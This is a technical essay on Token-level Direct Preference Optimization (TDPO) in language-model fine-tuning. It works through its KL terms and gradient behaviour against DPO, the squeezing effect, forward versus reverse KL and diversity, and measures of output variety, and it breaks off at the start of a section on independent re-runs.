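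The difference also affects how each method assigns credit. DPO gives a token an implicit reward of β times its log-ratio, and TDPO1 adds β times the KL at that position to that reward. At their respective targets, only DPO gives token A credit for leading to a better choice later. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) discusses both methods under token-level rewards.

DPO's objective already includes a per-token KL penalty, because the chain rule splits its reverse KL into one term per position. TDPO computes a KL at each position during training, but its derivation doesn't show that DPO's objective needs an extra KL penalty.

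### What TDPO2 gives up

The weight α and the stop-gradient break the derivation in different places.

The theorem requires the coefficient α on δ to be 1. At any other value, u − αδ is not the difference between the sums of the reference model's advantages. Zeng and colleagues introduce α as a practical control and do not derive it.

Without the stop-gradient, an α between 0 and 1 has a sensible interpretation. Each prefix gets a value, computed backward from the end of the response, equal to α times the plain average of its continuations' values plus 1 − α times their soft average. Using these values to reweight the reference model's next-token probabilities gives a policy for which u − αδ reproduces the correct preferences. This policy is TDPO1's target when α = 1 and DPO's when α = 0. At α = 0.5, the value after A is 1.217, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.554.

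When α is above 1, the soft average gets a negative weight, so the policy avoids prefixes where the next choice matters. At α = 2, it chooses A with probability 0.393, and the expected reward falls to 1.299. At α = 5, the probability is 0.150 and the expected reward is 1.114. Zeng and colleagues found that higher α made the reward harder to optimize. The changing target may be part of the reason, although TDPO2's stop-gradient also affects the outcome.

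The stop-gradient breaks the maximum likelihood step. For a pair of responses y_1 and y_2, let p be the probability that raters prefer y_1. In TDPO1, once the policy predicts p correctly, the updates from the two possible labels cancel on average and training can settle. In TDPO2 they don't cancel. Whichever response the rater rejects, the update pushes that response's KL down, and no opposite push acts on the chosen response's KL. The average gradient left over is

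p(1 − p) · αβ · ∇[ D(y_1) + D(y_2) ].

Gradient descent therefore keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference model on both responses, even when its predictions are already correct.

If A is part of the prompt, the only choice left is between X and Y, and raters prefer X 88.1 percent of the time. The two responses have the same prefix before that choice, so δ is zero, and DPO and TDPO1 both converge to a probability of 0.881 for X. TDPO2 with α = 0.5 converges to 0.840, which understates how often raters prefer X.

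In TDPO2, then, the forward KL does act as a penalty. Zeng and colleagues say they chose the stop-gradient for stable training, and the resulting penalty may be useful, but it doesn't follow from their theorem.

### Does TDPO model preferences between tokens?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that TDPO is less of a token-level method than its name suggests. It still applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole responses, and they think it mainly changes how the signal from each label is spread across positions. They want a policy that makes the best choice at every prefix, which they say TDPO leaves implicit. They expect the problem to be worse in long responses, where a small early error can affect everything that follows.

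They are right about the preference model. TDPO1 applies one sigmoid to the difference between two sums, and the rater's label doesn't identify which tokens made the response better.

However, TDPO1's target is optimal at every prefix for TDPO's one-step objective, and Nguyen and colleagues adopt the same objective and advantage formula. The disagreement is about whether comparisons of whole responses can lead the policy to that target.

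In principle they can. The log-ratio plus the KL at a position averages zero under the reference model, whatever the policy. The true advantages also average zero, so the error at each position does too. Zhang proves for a related loss that, when errors have this property, the expected square of their sum over a response equals the sum of their expected squares. Therefore, if the errors sum to zero for every response the reference model could write, the error at every position must be zero. Zhang credits language models with help on the paper's proofs, but this step is easy to check by hand because the cross terms average zero.

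If TDPO1 fits every pairwise preference perfectly, the summed error is the same for all responses to a prompt. Its average is zero, so it must be zero for every response. DPO has a similar guarantee for its own target, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine every next-token distribution.

Real datasets are far from meeting this condition. Beyond the first few tokens, most prefixes occur only once, and a single label for two 300-token responses constrains only a sum of 600 terms. Many ways of dividing the credit among tokens fit that label equally well, so the objection matters in practice, and it applies equally to DPO.

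Nguyen and colleagues have no token-level labels, so they apply the label for the whole response to every pair of tokens at the same position and use a Bradley–Terry model for each position. This generally conflicts with a Bradley–Terry model for whole responses.

For example, if the reward of AX is raised from 2 to 4, the average reward under the reference model is 2 after A and 1 after B, so the token-level model predicts that raters prefer A to B 73.1 percent of the time. If raters follow the whole-response model, AX beats a response starting with B 95.3 percent of the time, and AY beats it 26.9 percent of the time. AX and AY are equally common, so the response starting with A wins only 61.1 percent of these comparisons. The token-level model is therefore a different assumption about raters and needs its own evidence.

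## What the gradients do to chosen and rejected responses

Zeng and colleagues justify the stop-gradient in TDPO2 by the direction in which each KL term pushes the policy. They describe the directions correctly but leave out how the KL terms combine with the rest of the update. In the full update at one position, the KL term slows the policy's drift on rejected responses but doesn't stop it.

### The argument for the stop-gradient

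For one preference pair, a step of gradient descent on the TDPO1 loss moves the parameters in the direction

σ(−u + δ) · (∇u − ∇δ).

The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1. In the second factor, ∇u is the DPO part, while −∇δ lowers the rejected response's KL and raises the chosen response's. When the rejected response has the larger KL, both changes narrow the gap between the two KLs, but only lowering the rejected response's KL brings the policy back towards the reference model.

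Zeng and colleagues explain the rise in the chosen KL by treating the average log-ratio at each position as a baseline. This average, taken under the reference model, equals minus the forward KL. TDPO1 compares the log-ratio of each response token with the baseline. On a chosen token, the loss falls if the token's log-ratio rises or if the baseline falls, and the baseline falls when the KL rises. They say that the rise in KL speeds up training, but they prefer stability, so TDPO2 blocks the gradient that causes it. On a rejected token, the signs reverse and the gradient lowers the KL, so they keep it.

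They also argue that the weight helps restore balance, because a larger δ raises σ(−u + δ) and so gives unbalanced pairs larger updates. But the weight multiplies ∇u too, including the push against the rejected response that tends to open the gap. In the earlier worked example, the weight rises only slightly, from 0.444 for DPO to 0.452 for TDPO1.

### The update at one position

The formulas in this subsection follow from the loss definitions and do not appear in Zeng and colleagues' analysis. They treat the logits at one position as free parameters, which an update can change without affecting any other position. They also omit the common weight βσ(−v), where v is the value inside the sigmoid.

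Two derivatives are enough. The direction that raises log π_θ(y) is e_y − π_θ, where e_y is 1 at token y and 0 elsewhere. The direction that lowers the forward KL is π_ref − π_θ. On a rejected token, DPO applies the first with its sign reversed, and TDPO adds α times the second:

−e_y + π_θ + α(π_ref − π_θ) = −e_y + (1 − α)π_θ + απ_ref.

Here α = 0 gives DPO, and α = 1 gives TDPO1 as well as TDPO2 with that setting.

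At the second position of the rejected response in the worked example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy probabilities are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. The rejected token is token 2.

| Change in logits | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | −0.95 | 0.15 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.825 | 0.175 |
| α = 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |

In each row, the logit of token 2 falls and the logits of the other two tokens rise by the same total amount. DPO divides this increase in proportion to the policy's current probabilities, 0.8 and 0.15. At α = 1, the KL term makes the division proportional to the reference model's probabilities instead, 0.5 and 0.2.

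That is true of the logits but only partly true of the probabilities. A token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average logit change under the policy, and token 1 dominates that average. For a small step of size η, DPO raises token 1's probability by 0.148η and lowers token 3's by 0.070η. At α = 1, token 1 still gains 0.084η and token 3 loses 0.029η, though it is already below its reference probability. Token 3's probability would rise only at an α above about 1.7.

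The KL at this position also keeps rising, at a rate of 0.47η under DPO, 0.39η at α = 0.5 and 0.32η at α = 1. The default setting, α = 0.5, therefore slows the growth here by about a sixth. This agrees with the claim by Zeng and colleagues that the term constrains the growth rate, but slowing the growth is a much weaker constraint than limiting the KL.

### The chosen response

On a chosen token, DPO and TDPO2 both push the logits in the direction e_y − π_θ, which shrinks to zero as the policy's probability for that token approaches 1. In TDPO1, the gradient of the KL term cancels π_θ and leaves e_y − π_ref, which stays the same however far the policy has moved from the reference.

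Suppose the chosen token is token 1, with the same reference probabilities as before. TDPO1 always pushes the logits in the direction (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Once the policy's probabilities are 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, the DPO direction is (0.01, −0.006, −0.004). A high probability for the chosen token therefore doesn't shrink the TDPO1 update as it does the DPO update, although the common weight still reduces the TDPO1 update as the pair becomes easier to classify.

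In DPO, the log-ratio of this token can't exceed 0.69, because its probability can't exceed one. TDPO1 adds the KL, which has no upper bound. The sum is 2.30 when the token's probability is 0.99 and 4.61 when it is 0.9999, with the remainder split between the other tokens in the same proportions. Nearly all of the increase comes from making two already rare alternatives rarer. TDPO1 can therefore lower its loss by moving away from the reference model on the chosen response, even when the chosen token's probability can barely rise. The stop-gradient removes that incentive, so the calculation supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to add it.

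### Comparison with the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a side effect of DPO's update on a rejected token, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one softmax output moves most of the lost probability to the most likely other output. For a single prediction, they prove that the rejected output's probability falls and the most likely alternative's rises. The probabilities of other outputs usually fall too, especially when the model was already confident or the rejected output was already unlikely.

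The DPO row in the table shows the mechanism. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where a negative update raises each alternative token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternative gains the most, and its increased probability gives it a larger share of the next update. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the effect strengthens late in DPO training, because the rejected responses have become very unlikely by then.

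Measurements on real models fit this account. Ren and Sutherland tracked the tokens the model ranked highest at each position along the chosen response. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while every other type of response in the study became less likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on the Anthropic HH dialogue dataset. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the highest-ranked tokens rose by 5.85.

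TDPO weakens the feedback because the frozen reference model determines part of each logit increase. The size of the benefit follows from the update formulas. Start with the policy equal to the reference model and apply small updates until token 2 has fallen from 0.3 to 0.001:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| TDPO, α = 1 | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.076 |
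| Reference proportions | 0.714 | 0.001 | 0.285 |

The last row keeps the reference model's ratio between tokens 1 and 3. With the KL term, token 3 ends up with more than twice its probability under DPO, but still far less than its probability under the reference model. The result for α = 0.5 is between those for DPO and α = 1. Even at α = 1, every update raises the logit of the reference model's most likely token more than that of any other alternative, so the policy still becomes more concentrated.

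The KL term helps least in the case Ren and Sutherland consider most serious. If another model wrote the rejected response, some of its tokens may have been very unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives such a token a probability of 0.001 and a different token 0.98. The KL term then directs almost all of the increase in probability to the second token, as DPO does. The term opposes departures from the reference model, so it offers little protection against squeezing when the reference model is sharply peaked.

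Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens the push instead of redirecting it. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1, which falls as the policy's typical token probability on that response falls. With the default settings for the version that uses the whole response, the gate in the worked example is 0.64. The update at the second position becomes (0.51, −0.61, 0.10), which points in the same direction as DPO's but is about two-thirds as long. In their Pythia experiment, the chosen log-probability rose by 1.17 to 1.30 with gating, whereas it fell by 11.90 under DPO. The average log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.42 to 3.86 with gating, compared with 27.55 under DPO. The experiment included four existing remedies but not TDPO, so it does not show whether Gate-DPO or TDPO controls squeezing better.

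Another remedy, from Ren and Sutherland, is to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that DPO doesn't start by pushing down responses that are already improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69 percent of comparisons with the baseline's, with ChatGPT as the judge. But Mouiche and Bahi found that with this remedy the log-probability of chosen responses still fell by 12.20, slightly more than without it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow along directions where the loss curves sharply. Its method penalizes that curvature by computing the gradient after slightly perturbing the output layer.

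Unlikely rejected responses aren't always harmful. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on coding problems with DPO, choosing rejected answers from a fixed pool generated by a smaller model. Favoring answers that were less likely under the reference model gave a success rate of 63.14 percent, against 61.88 percent for more likely ones. This is a reason not to judge a preference method by log-probabilities alone, although success on code doesn't measure squeezing.

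The single-position calculation can't explain why chosen responses become less likely, because it treats the logits as free parameters, in which case the update on a chosen token always raises its probability. In a real network, all positions share parameters, so lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a formula that combines the error at the trained position, how strongly that position influences another, and the effect of the resulting logit change on probabilities. TDPO changes the error term. Whether that is enough to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely depends on how strongly the two responses influence each other, which only experiments can measure.

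### When the KL gradient disappears

At initialization, every KL is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 make the same first update. After that, the KL term contributes α(π_ref − π_θ) on a rejected token, which grows only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

The two responses also share at least one prefix, because both begin immediately after the prompt. Let y_w and y_l stand for their next tokens after a shared prefix. Adding the chosen and rejected updates gives

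- DPO and TDPO1: e_{y_w} − e_{y_l}
- TDPO2: e_{y_w} − e_{y_l} + α(π_ref − π_θ).

Where the chosen and rejected responses have the same preceding tokens, the KL gradients cancel in TDPO1 but leave a pull towards the reference model in TDPO2. The same would happen on an unmasked prompt, and it also holds in a real network. If the next tokens are also the same, DPO and TDPO1 make no update at that position, while TDPO2 applies only the pull. On pairs with long identical openings, such as an answer and a lightly edited copy, TDPO2 therefore acts as an ordinary KL penalty along the opening.

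But that pull also weakens once the policy has fitted the pair, because βσ(−v) multiplies the KL gradient too. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the rejected log-probability fell by 14.45 more than the chosen one. At the usual β of 0.1, that gap would reduce σ(−v) under DPO from 0.5 to 0.19. A KL penalty added outside the sigmoid would not shrink with σ(−v).

The KL term also doesn't necessarily stop a rejected token's probability from falling towards zero. Once the token is rare, lowering its log-probability by 1 improves the DPO part of the update by 1 and worsens the KL part by about απ_ref(y). When απ_ref(y) is below 1, the improvement is larger, so the loss keeps pushing the probability towards zero. This is always the case at the default α of 0.5, and it is the case in TDPO1 unless the reference model gave the token a probability of 1.

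When απ_ref(y) is above 1, the push on the rejected token stops at a probability of

(απ_ref(y) − 1) / (α − 1).

At α = 5, the largest value that Zeng and colleagues tried, a token with a reference probability of 0.3 stops falling at 0.125, and one with 0.9 stops at 0.875. Training can therefore barely discourage a response made up of tokens with high reference probability. This may be another reason why Zeng and colleagues found the reward harder to optimize at high α.

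### β sets the step size

For a given policy and a single pair, β changes only the size of the update, because it scales the log-ratios and the KL difference equally. In a batch, β can also change the update's direction, because the sigmoid that weights each pair depends on β.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) analyzes how β scales the gradient in DPO and related losses, including TDPO. Let M be the value inside the sigmoid divided by β. The gradient of the TDPO loss with respect to M is −βσ(−βM). M is 0 at the first step, so the first gradient is proportional to β, as in DPO. In DPO runs with Qwen3-4B, the measured size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2 percent while β varied twentyfold.

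The consequence is that a smaller β doesn't always let the policy move further. Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops when the size of the gradient with respect to M falls below a small tolerance τ. DPO then reaches a value of M equal to

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, training never starts. The policy's distance from the reference model peaks when β is about 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. In one series of runs with plain gradient descent, the final KL from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the policy barely moved at very small β.

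Adaptive optimizers cancel much of this effect. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which removes any constant factor, and Kruzhilov estimates that this works well for β between 0.01 and 0.2. RMSprop, which Zeng and colleagues used, does a similar division. At their β of 0.1, changing β should therefore mainly affect how soon each pair's weight fades, and affect the size of the first updates much less.

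For TDPO, Kruzhilov's stopping formula limits only M, which combines the log-ratios with the KL difference. Many different pairs of KL values for the two responses can give the same M.

### Balance and the size of the divergence

A KL difference of zero doesn't mean the policy is close to the reference model. The difference is zero if both responses in a pair have a sequential KL of 2, and also if both have a sequential KL of 200. For the same u, the TDPO loss is the same in both cases, although the sequential KL on these responses is a hundred times as large in the second.

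TDPO1 can balance the two KLs by raising the chosen KL or lowering the rejected KL, since equal changes reduce its loss by the same amount. TDPO2 removes the gradient term that raises the chosen KL, but it directly limits that KL only where the two responses share a prefix. Elsewhere, its direct update on the chosen response differs from DPO's only in the weight shared by all gradient terms.

A larger chosen KL also weakens the restraint on the rejected response, because the stop-gradient blocks the chosen KL's gradient but leaves its value in the sigmoid. With u = 1, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a rejected KL of 30, a chosen KL of zero makes the value inside the sigmoid −0.5 and the gradient weight 0.62. If the chosen KL is 30 instead, the value is 1 and the weight is 0.27. The restraint on the rejected response is then less than half as strong, only because the policy has moved further from the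 reference model on the chosen response.

Matching loss curves don't rule out this kind of drift. Two of Kruzhilov's DPO runs with different values of β had almost identical validation losses, but their KL from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss and the KL difference can both look normal while the KLs on the chosen and rejected responses grow together, so an experimenter has to measure each KL separately to find out whether TDPO keeps a policy close to its reference model.

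## Forward KL and diversity

Zeng and colleagues expect TDPO's forward KL term to limit the policy's drift and keep its answers varied. They take the idea about variety from f-DPO, an earlier DPO variant, where it is based on a textbook argument about the two directions of KL. That argument applies to a policy that minimizes a forward KL, but TDPO doesn't minimize one.

### The mass-covering argument

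In the earlier drinks example, forward KL rose steeply as the policy dropped coffee, while reverse KL barely changed. This is why mode-covering behavior is also called mass-covering or zero-avoiding.

If a developer caps the reverse KL at 0.68 in that example, the policy can give coffee zero probability. With the same cap on forward KL, it must give coffee a probability of at least 0.065.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses Pinsker's inequality to add a second guarantee. If the forward KL is at most D, no output's probability can differ from its target by more than √(D/2). But the inequality also holds for reverse KL, so capping that gives the same guarantee. When D is 0.68, the permitted difference is 0.58, which is too large to protect coffee in either case.

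The usual illustration of forward and reverse KL, which *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reproduces, fits a model with one peak to a distribution with two. Forward KL spreads the model over both peaks, while reverse KL concentrates it on one. They differ because the model can't match both peaks. In preference training, the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so it can match every peak, and training on the preference data moves it away. The illustration doesn't cover this case, where the KL term competes with a reward.

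### f-DPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) replaced the reverse KL in DPO's objective with other f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, under the reference model, of a convex function f of the ratio w = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Reverse KL uses f(w) = w log w, and forward KL uses f(w) = −log w.

At the optimum, the reward satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(w) + λ(x) − μ(y),

where f′ is the derivative of f, λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and μ(y) keeps them from going negative. λ(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, but μ(y) generally doesn't. Wang and colleagues show that μ(y) is zero when f′ is undefined at zero, because the optimal policy then gives every response some probability. Both directions of KL meet this condition. So does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, and so does a family of α-divergences that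 runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. (This α is unrelated to TDPO's.)

They trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH dialogues and sampled 25 responses per test prompt. They used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, here the last 5 percent of the probability. These are some of the results at a temperature of 1.0:

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Predictive entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
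|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most diversity on all four measures but the lowest accuracy. Lower self-BLEU means more diversity, while higher scores mean more on the other three measures. If accuracy means the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, forward KL's 54.30 percent is only a little better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues object that f-DPO only trades accuracy against diversity by swapping divergences, and they want TDPO to improve both.

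Even with the same β, the policy also has to move much further under some divergences than others. At β = 0.1, DPO needs a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios to reach 2 inside the sigmoid. The forward KL version reaches 2 once the rejected response's probability has fallen to about a twentieth of its starting value, a log-ratio of only −3. The forward KL policy can therefore reach the same value while staying much closer to the reference model. This alone may explain some of its diversity, and DPO with a larger β would stay closer too.

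Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The Jensen–Shannon policy beat the reverse KL policy despite its slightly lower ranking accuracy. It also beat the α-divergence policy, which did slightly better than the forward KL policy. Ranking accuracy is evidently an imperfect guide to the quality of generated answers, though forward KL looks weak on both measures.

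Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, point out that no value of α in f-DPO gave better alignment than ordinary DPO. They borrowed the reward shape of the α-divergences, averaged over response length and removed the reference model. With α tuned, their method beat SimPO, which has the same design but a logarithmic reward, by a relative 7 to 10 percent on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Without a reference model, α no longer describes a divergence, but it changes how strongly the loss pushes as a response becomes less likely, which may also be how it affects f-DPO.

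### Why the argument doesn't carry over to TDPO

The mass-covering argument holds only if the loss rises with the forward KL. TDPO1's loss falls as the KL on chosen responses rises, and TDPO2 penalizes the KL only along rejected responses, including any prefixes they share with chosen ones. Training makes rejected responses less likely, so the policy seldom reaches their later prefixes when it generates text. Any extra diversity elsewhere has to come indirectly, through the parameters that all prefixes share.

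Zeng and colleagues are also of two minds about reverse KL. They suspect it of reducing diversity in DPO, yet they include a reverse KL penalty in TDPO's own objective to maintain diversity. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to reconcile the two positions:

−KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = H(π_θ) + E[ log π_ref(y|x) ], with y sampled from π_θ.

H is entropy, so a reverse KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. It preserves more diversity than no penalty would, though another penalty might preserve more.

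In the earlier two-token example, the reference model gives all four responses the same probability, so the identity's second term is constant and DPO's target has the highest entropy of any policy with the same expected reward. At β = 0.1, TDPO1's target has an expected reward of 1.5 and an entropy of 1.04. DPO's target reaches the same expected reward at β = 0.91, with an entropy of 1.12. TDPO1's target is more varied than DPO's at an equal β, but a developer could get higher entropy at the same expected reward by raising β in DPO. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between reward and entropy. The example doesn't settle what happens in practice, because real reference models are far from uniform and training rarely reaches its target.

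### Dataset prefixes and sampled prefixes

TDPO's sequential KLs estimate the sequence-level forward KL only if the reference model generated the dataset's responses. In the earlier example with openings A and B, the true forward KL is 1.96. If the dataset came from another model that opens with B half the time, the average sequential KL would be 2.76.

For the HH dialogues, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses. This improves the model less on the rejected responses, where TDPO2 applies its KL penalty.

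When the reference model did write the responses, forward KL has the advantage that its gradients at each position add up to the gradient of the whole sequence-level forward KL. This holds because the reference model is frozen, so updating the policy doesn't change which prefixes occur. Reverse KL lacks this property because its prefixes come from the policy. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, show that each token's term in the sequence-level gradient of reverse KL includes the divergence at all later tokens, while a token-level penalty includes only the divergence at the token's own position. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* adds that estimates of the later-token part can be very noisy. For long chains of reasoning, Zhang and Ba found that the sequence-level version didn't help, and they recommend the token-level one.

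TDPO2 can't fully use this advantage, because it penalizes the KL mainly on the half of the responses that raters disliked.

### Does KL direction cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse means that a policy concentrates on a few outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the direction of the KL is usually not the main cause. With a reverse KL penalty, training moves the policy toward the same target distribution as in DPO's derivation. If that target has a single peak, a policy that matches it perfectly has still collapsed.

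The odds of two responses under the target are

π*(y_1|x)/π*(y_2|x) = ( π_ref(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_2|x) ) · exp( (r_1 − r_2)/β ),

where r_1 and r_2 are their rewards. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of just 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay where the reference model put them, so a correct but unusual answer remains unusual whatever the value of β.

A forward KL penalty leads to a different target, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this target may not cover much either. The formula for it follows from the f-DPO reward: π*(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x)/(λ(x) − r(x, y)). Here are both targets for three responses at β = 0.1:

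| Response | Reward | Reference model | Reverse KL target | Forward KL target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.731 | 0.863 |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.089 |

Forward KL almost eliminates the second good response and keeps the bad one. Its target also has the lower entropy, 0.49 against 0.59. If the second response also had a reward of 1, both targets would treat the two good responses equally. The forward KL target would then have the higher entropy, 0.93 against 0.70, but only because it still gives the bad response a probability of 9 percent. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also notes that covering more of a distribution can mean putting probability on poor outputs.

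As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaving the KL term unchanged and raising the rewards of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. They report that this improves both quality and diversity, with either direction of KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the reward objective and that the KL penalty only resists it.

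*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) takes the opposite view for tasks where a program can check the answer, and calls reverse KL a primary cause of lost diversity. Using forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to rehearse what the model could already do gave better results than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in mathematics and database queries. The gains appeared on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with both single and multiple attempts at each problem.

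That is substantial evidence that the method works, but it is less clear that the direction of the KL explains why. GRPO normally estimates its reverse KL with K3, and Zhang and Ba list K3's gradient as that of the forward KL. If the GRPO baselines used K3, they lost diversity despite having forward KL gradients at each position, so the rehearsal may matter more than the direction of the KL.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "forward KL" for two different things. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses forward KL to encourage the policy to cover the reward-weighted target, meaning the range of good answers. That target is hard to sample from, so the method approximates it within groups of responses. TDPO measures its forward KL from the reference model, whose range also includes bad answers.

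These results come from reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses and receives rewards for them throughout training. DPO and TDPO train on a fixed dataset, so the trained policy may be far from any target policy, especially on responses outside the dataset. The work of GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describes the policy that DPO's derivation aims for better than it describes the policy a particular run produces. It still weakens the inference that using forward KL leads to diverse responses, and TDPO's term differs more from a plain forward KL penalty than anything they studied.

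### Measures of diversity

Predictive entropy is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, even if they all mean the same thing. Eight equally likely phrasings of one answer have an entropy of 2.08, while two equally likely opposite answers have an entropy of 0.69. Incoherent text can have the highest entropy. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of 10.8 per token.

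Longer responses raise the total, so some researchers divide by length. For forward KL f-DPO, Wang and colleagues report 13.01 and Zeng and colleagues report 4.708 with the same dataset and base model, so the two papers probably scale the measure differently.

Zucchet and Linderman found that a student model trained to imitate a teacher by minimizing forward KL ends up with higher entropy than the teacher. In their language-model experiments, reverse KL caused no such increase on average. Extra entropy after forward KL training can therefore come from imitation error rather than from new kinds of answers.

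Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. It uses BLEU to score the overlap in short word sequences between each response and the rest of the sample. Paraphrases and nonsense both lower the score, so both look diverse. The score also depends on the number of responses in the sample, since more responses offer more chances of a match. In the f-DPO experiments, the reverse KL policy's self-BLEU was 0.880 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.867 at 0.6. This drop would suggest more varied responses at the lower temperature, but Distinct-2 fell from 0.151 to 0.062, which suggests less variety.

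Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a sample divided by the total number of words, and Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of adjacent words. Low scores can indicate a narrow vocabulary. Both scores also tend to fall as the sample grows, because common words recur. For example, 60 different words out of 100 give a Distinct-1 of 0.6, but 250 out of 1,000 give only 0.25. A policy can therefore look more diverse because it writes shorter answers. It can also look more diverse because it makes spelling mistakes, which count as different words.

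Entailment-based measures are meant to compare meaning. A classifier labels whether one response implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that imply each other count as similar, and contradictory pairs usually count as the most different. This handles paraphrases better than counting words does. But two answers to a factual question may contradict each other because one is wrong, and an incoherent answer can also count as different because it implies nothing. Classifiers trained on pairs of short sentences may be unreliable on long responses.

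For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c out of n sampled attempts are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 50 percent but differ greatly in how many of the problems they can solve. If one always solves the same half of the problems, its pass@8 is still 50 percent. If the other solves every problem half the time, its pass@8 is 99.6 percent.

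Of the five measures, only pass@k tests whether the variety is useful. A high score can still come from luck, since random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94 percent. Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so it needs to be read alongside pass@1. It doesn't apply to open-ended conversation.

### What would show a better trade-off

Raising the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, makes a model's output more varied. In the f-DPO experiments, raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL policy's Distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 increased it only to 0.210. The reverse KL policy must reach 0.210 somewhere between the two temperatures. The important comparison is which policy gives better answers at that level of diversity, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

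A convincing test of TDPO would sample from DPO and TDPO policies at several temperatures and score the same responses for both quality and diversity. TDPO has the better trade-off if its responses are better than DPO's at equal diversity across the practical range of temperatures. If its results fall on DPO's quality-diversity curve, changing DPO's sampling temperature would achieve the same trade-off as adding the KL term.

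The test should also vary β for both methods. Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs can't measure the quality of responses, because it involves no generated text and doesn't change with temperature. Judges should score the sampled responses, with similar lengths for both methods, so that incoherent answers get low quality scores even if they raise entropy.

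## Independent re-runs of TDPO

Three research groups have trained models with unmodified TDPO as a baseline for their own methods and compared the results with DPO's. On most benchmarks the two methods score within a point or two of each other, and neither is consistently ahead. The groups that measured diversity found little difference between them. These re-runs are a limited test of TDPO, because one group may have given the KL term almost no weight and none of them tracked how far TDPO moved the policy on chosen and rejected responses.

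### Models, data and settings

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, ran TDPO1 and TDPO2 on four tasks. Jun Wang is an author of both that paper and the original TDPO paper, so these runs are not entirely independent. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, ran a single version of TDPO in five settings. Here are the settings in those two papers:

| Model | Preference data | β | Weight on the KL difference |
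|---|---|---|---|
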